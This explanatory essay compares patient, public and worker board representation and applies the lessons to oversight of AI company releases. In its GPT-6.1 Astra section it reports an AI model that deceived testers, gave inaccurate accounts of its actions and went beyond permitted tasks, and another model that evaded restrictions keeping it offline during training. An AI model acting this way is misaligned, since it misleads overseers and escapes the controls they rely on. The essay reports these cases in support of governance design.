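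The government announced in its ten-year health plan in July 2025 that it would abolish the councils, and the Health Bill would remove the elections and the governors' powers. In the May 2026 text of the *Health Bill* (2026), the Department of Health and Social Care argued that governors partly duplicate the work of national regulators and that trusts should design their own ways of listening to patients. The Health Secretary would appoint the chairs and other non-executive directors. The Liberal Democrat Helen Morgan warned that this meant appointing 143 chairs and about 1,000 other directors, enough to create a bottleneck and tempt a minister to choose political allies.

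Trusts could still consult patients however they liked, but NHS Providers, which represents them, notes that none could keep a council with its present powers. It takes no position on abolition, partly because it sells training to governors and would gain from keeping them. *Navigating uncertainty around Councils of Governors* (NHS Providers, 2026) discloses this conflict of interest.

The governors still have their powers. The bill had moved to the House of Lords by mid-November 2026, according to Weightmans' *Health Bill 2026* (2026), and the government wants it to become law by April 2027. In October, according to UA.News' *Міністерка Купер зберегла Healthwatch England*, ministers dropped a related plan to abolish Healthwatch England, which collects patients' experiences. Healthwatch can publicise problems but, unlike the governors, can't appoint the people responsible for fixing them.

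Johnson admitted that the elections had attracted little interest but thought the answer was better local involvement. An elected board at an AI company could face the same argument. If managers give elected members little of what they need to do their job, the members achieve little, and the company can then cite their record as a reason to abolish their positions.

### Workers on German supervisory boards

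German law separates a large company's management board, which runs the company, from its supervisory board. The supervisory board appoints and dismisses the management board's members and must approve certain large decisions. Under the system called **codetermination**, workers elect a third of the supervisory board in companies with more than 500 employees in Germany and half in those with more than 2,000.

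Worker members hold half the seats but slightly less than half the power, because shareholders can choose the chair, who has a second vote if the board ties twice. The worker members include employees, union representatives and one senior manager. A company with more than 20,000 employees has ten worker directors, three of them from unions.

Only employees in Germany can vote for the worker representatives on a German company's supervisory board. A shareholder in the travel company TUI, which employed about 50,000 people but only about a fifth of them in Germany, argued that excluding the rest broke European law. The European Court of Justice rejected his argument in 2017. An AI company that copied this system would deny a vote to data labellers outside its home country, such as those in Nairobi.

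*Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021), the best study of its effects, uses a change in the law. From August 1994, new stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees no longer had to give workers a third of the seats, while slightly older ones still did. The study compares the two groups and finds no effect on wages or on workers' share of the company's income. The companies with worker directors invested at least as much as the others, and perhaps more.

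Fears that worker directors would drive away investment therefore look exaggerated, at least where workers hold a third of the seats. Such a minority may change little because the shareholders' directors can always outvote it. The evidence on equal representation is less favourable. Gorton and Schmid (2004), in *Capital, Labor, and the Firm*, estimated that companies where workers held half the seats traded at a 31 percent discount to those where workers held a third. The companies with equal representation were also larger, which makes it hard to attribute the whole discount to worker directors. A lower share price could also reflect a transfer from shareholders to workers, worse management, or both.

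| | American health centres | English foundation trusts | Large German companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sits | At least 51% patients | Mostly governors elected by the public, patients and staff | One-third or one-half worker directors |
| What they control | Services, policies and the choice of director | Appointment of non-executive directors; consent to major changes | Appointment of managers; consent to major decisions |
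| Who is missing | Many typical low-income patients | Patients who never became members | Employees outside Germany |
| Evidence on performance | Good care, but the boards' effect is unknown | Little change after conversion to a trust | Little effect with a third of seats; disputed with half |

### How lay members come to depend on managers

Worker directors know their company from the inside, but they can miss what its engineers are doing. Half of Volkswagen's supervisory board represented workers while the company sold diesel cars with software designed to pass emissions tests. American researchers noticed that the cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory, and US regulators exposed the software in 2015. The directors needed someone to test the cars independently, because more meetings would probably not have revealed the software to them.

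An AI company's board should be able to order tests from outside evaluators, who should report to it before managers edit the results. If evaluators see only the tests that managers choose, they can confirm the managers' figures without finding what is missing. German law provides a precedent. Any member of a supervisory board can require management to report to the whole board, and the board can hire its own experts at the company's expense.

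Training can also make a board dependent on the organisation it supervises. English law requires a foundation trust to make sure its governors have the skills they need, so the trust arranges the training of the people who supervise it. Robert Francis's public inquiry into poor care at Stafford Hospital recommended in 2013 that national bodies review this training to make governors more independent and better able to expose poor care. An AI company's engineers could teach new directors how a reward model works, but they should not be the only people who explain what its failures mean.

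German unions have a better arrangement. They expect worker directors to give most of their board fees to the Hans Böckler Foundation, a union-linked body that provides training and research. A worker director can ask the foundation about a takeover without relying on the managers who proposed it. On an AI board, one adviser for each group might cost too much, but the members could share an office whose staff they hire and whose budget managers can't cut.

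Board members need to be paid for the time it takes to use the advice. An older federal policy, *III. Governance*, describes health centre board members as people who volunteer their time. Suppose a director of an AI company has to read 200 pages before each monthly meeting. At 20 pages an hour, the reading alone takes 10 hours. A retired executive could do this unpaid, but a warehouse shift worker probably couldn't. If the company paid only expenses, its board would consist of people who could afford to work unpaid.

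Pay can also compromise directors. Managers at Volkswagen secretly gave about €2 million in bonuses to Klaus Volkert, the head of the works council and a member of the supervisory board, and a court sent him to prison in 2008. The founding documents of an AI company should fix directors' pay in advance and put an outside body in charge of changing it, so that directors don't have to ask the chief executive for a raise.

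Directors can also face conflicts between the company and the group they represent. In 2008 the union Verdi went on strike against Lufthansa while its leader, Frank Bsirske, was deputy chairman of the airline's supervisory board. Verdi's members could reasonably want him to win higher pay, but he also had a duty to the company. American health centres try to limit conflicts by excluding employees and their close relatives from the board. At most half of the non-patient members may earn more than a tenth of their income from health care.

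A similar rule for an AI company could exclude people who work for a competitor or a major supplier. It should not exclude a patients' representative merely because safer medical answers would benefit her, since that interest is the reason she has a seat.

Even honest, well-paid members may come to resemble the professionals they oversee. This begins before they join, because nominators look for candidates who can read accounts, and Wright's findings suggest that such selection can make a board very different from its patients. Once in office, a director who has spent three years in meetings with engineers may come to share their view that a small gap in interview rates is unavoidable, without noticing when she changed her mind.

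Short terms would limit this, but would also remove directors just as they began to understand the work. Staggered four-year terms with a limit of two seem a reasonable compromise. Each director could also meet a panel of her constituents every few months. If they can't understand her explanation of a decision, or find it alarming, she should find out why before she defends the decision.

Secrecy makes those meetings harder. Hoffmann's (2026) training slides for health centre boards list the outcomes of votes and discussions as examples of information that members might agree to keep confidential. In Germany, a supervisory board member who reveals a company secret may be committing a crime. There are good reasons for both restrictions, but voters can't judge a director if they don't know how she voted.

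### What a board would have needed to judge GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

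The decision to pause the release involved a judgement about values as well as a technical one. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model had become less prone to "laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult. OpenAI had to balance persistence against the risk that the model would do something unsafe or unauthorised. An office worker who wants a report finished might accept more of that risk than a patient whose records the model can open. Directors who represent those people can argue about that balance without being engineers.

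They would need the right figures, though. Suppose staff gave 500 tasks each to the old and new models, and the old one exceeded its permission in 10 tasks and the new one in 20. (These numbers are invented.) The difference between the two rates, $p_2 - p_1$, is 2 percentage points, and its 95 percent confidence interval is approximately

$$p_2 - p_1 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

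where $n$ is the number of tasks per model. That runs from about −0.1 to 4.1 points, so a manager who wanted to release the model could say that the tests had not shown it to be worse. If staff ran 2,000 tasks on each model and found the same rates, the interval would be about 0.9 to 3.1 points, and the manager's argument would fail. A board that saw only the rates, 2 and 4 percent, couldn't tell these situations apart.

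The rates also don't show how serious the failures were. Sending an email without asking and deleting a patient's records would both count as exceeding permission. The board would therefore need to see the worst cases. It would also need to know how much the model's persistence had improved and what the alternatives to shelving it were, such as more training or a release with fewer tools.

| What the board would need | Who should check it | What the company could publish |
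|---|---|---|
| Both models' results on the same tests, with the number of tasks | Outside evaluators | The tests' names and purposes, the results and the limits |
| Full records of the worst failures | Evaluators and directors with secure access | A general description, without details that would help someone misuse the model |
| Test questions that staff have not trained on | Evaluators only | Nothing until the evaluators retire the questions |
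| Expected benefits and the cost of delay | The board's own advisers | A summary, leaving out customers' confidential plans |
| The alternatives to shelving | Evaluators and advisers | The board's choice, its vote and its reasons |

OpenAI disclosed much less. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, Jain said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the original report did not identify them. Outsiders can't tell how large the decline was or whether another company's model would have passed. Publishing the tests' names and overall scores would probably have carried little risk. Some technical details should stay secret for longer, especially those that reveal a weakness in a system other people still use.

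The board could have met in time to make this decision, but not on an ordinary schedule. If test results arrive at a random point between monthly meetings, the next meeting is about 15 days away on average and at most a month away. German supervisory boards normally must meet at least four times a year, and at that minimum the average wait would be about six weeks. An AI board needs a committee that can meet within two or three days of a test result and that has a place for the groups most at risk from the model.

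Some decisions are too urgent even for that. On 20 September, a different OpenAI model got around restrictions meant to keep it offline during training. Mint reported that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped roughly two and a half hours later. No elected committee could usefully have debated the alert. The board should decide in advance which events require staff to stop a run, and authorize any one of several named employees to do so. The board should also have to approve any restart, since by then it has time to ask what went wrong.

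OpenAI had no elected board, and its managers still shelved the model. This is evidence against the view that managers will always put a launch first, but it is a single decision, made after a summer of well-publicized safety incidents, and OpenAI can decide differently next time. An elected board could also be less cautious than managers if most of its voters used the product and wanted the new version.

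### Delay, shareholders and less democratic rivals

In a position paper for a machine learning conference, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, set out a scale for how much power a company or government has handed to a democratic process. They mostly have in mind assemblies chosen by lot, but they count elections too. Applied to the release of a new model, their levels would work like this:

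| Level | Who decides on a release |
|---|---|
| 0 | Managers decide alone |
| 1 | Managers ask for public advice when they want it |
| 2 | A democratic body makes a specific decision, which stands unless managers veto or amend it under agreed rules |
| 3 | The body's decision binds the company if it is feasible |
| 4 | Every planned release automatically triggers a binding decision |
| 5 | Democratic bodies also control when and how such decisions take place |

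A company can use different levels for different decisions. Ovadya and colleagues place Meta's Oversight Board at level 4 for individual posts, where its rulings bind the company, but at level 1 for its advice on wider policy. An elected board with power over every release would be at level 4. It would reach level 5 only if managers alone couldn't change its powers or elections.

Outside evaluators should judge what is feasible, since managers could otherwise turn a binding decision into advice.

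Ovadya and colleagues don't recommend the highest level for every decision. They warn that a process with uninformed or unrepresentative participants can bind a company to a bad decision, and they suggest judging the quality of a process before giving it more power. They think the moral case for sharing a decision is stronger when it affects third parties who can't easily opt out and when the effects are large enough to justify the cost. One example they give of such a decision is setting safety thresholds for releasing a powerful model.

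Critics say that democratic control would slow AI down. Ovadya and colleagues reply that it can be slow but doesn't have to be, given enough investment in better methods, and that good decisions may even speed up innovation. They give no timings to support this. The GPT-6.1 Astra case suggests that a prepared committee could probably make a release decision in days but could not respond to an alarm in minutes. It also suggests that a board that tried to approve every training change would be as slow as the critics fear.

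The objection about shareholders is that companies do the most good by maximising profit, so giving power to anyone but shareholders would make society poorer. Ovadya and colleagues answer that this holds only if companies bear the costs they impose on others, which usually takes effective government action. They add that public trust can be worth money, and that sharing some decisions would cost a company much less than a forced break-up or the loss of that trust. They don't estimate any of these costs.

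In Germany, worker directors with a third of the seats do not seem to have reduced investment, but share prices were lower under equal representation, which suggests that stronger worker representation may cost investors money. That is a reason to decide openly how much loss is acceptable. If a safer screening model earns 5 percent less, the applicants it screens may still have a good claim to it, even though shareholders lose.

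The hardest objection is that if democratic countries slow their companies down, a less democratic country may take the lead and use AI to dominate others. Ovadya and colleagues reply that people who fear this want to protect democratic values, and that governing AI democratically puts those values into practice. This is true but doesn't answer the objection, because a country can practice its values and still lose. They make a better argument elsewhere in the paper, where they say that open procedures can signal good intentions and make a commitment more stable, though a rival government might not believe the signal.

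### A board that binds only one company

A board at one company can't stop a competitor from releasing a similar model. Customers can also leave, and the board can then no longer help the people it meant to protect. How much these limits matter depends on the kind of harm.

Suppose the job-screening software now produces an 11-point gap in interview rates, and the board orders a version that reduces the gap to 5 points. Some employers switch to a competitor whose software has a gap of 14 points. If a share $k$ of them leave and all employers are the same size, the average gap is

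$$5(1-k) + 14k = 5 + 9k$$

The average stays below 11 points unless more than two-thirds of the employers switch. So one board can still do considerable good when each company mainly harms the people its own software judges. But applicants to the employers that switch are worse off, and their votes no longer affect the software that judges them.

One board's caution protects people less when any one company could cause a disaster for everyone. Suppose five companies each have an independent 2 percent chance per year of releasing a catastrophically dangerous model. The chance that at least one does so is $1 - 0.98^5$, or about 9.6 percent. If one board reduced its company's chance to zero by pausing, the total would fall only to about 7.8 percent. It could fall even less if the other companies took more risks to catch up during the pause.

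An agreement between competitors to delay a dangerous kind of model could breach antitrust law, and compliance would be hard to verify, but the board could publish its safety limits so that a regulator could apply them to every company. Ovadya and colleagues argue that governments can't do the job alone, because AI companies have better information, can act sooner and operate across borders. These are good reasons to have a board as well as regulation, but not to replace regulation with a board.

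Governments helped solve this problem for the lay boards in health care and German industry. A patient majority is normally a condition of the federal grant, and English law gave every foundation trust a council of governors. Germany required all its large companies to have worker directors, so a company could not undercut its German competitors by refusing them.

Companies have limited the effect of the German rules by becoming European companies, a legal form available across the EU, before they have 500 or 2,000 employees. They can then usually keep their existing level of worker representation as they grow. An AI company could also avoid a requirement for an elected board by moving its legal home to a country without one. A government could discourage this by applying the requirement to every company that sells a powerful model in its market, wherever the company is based.
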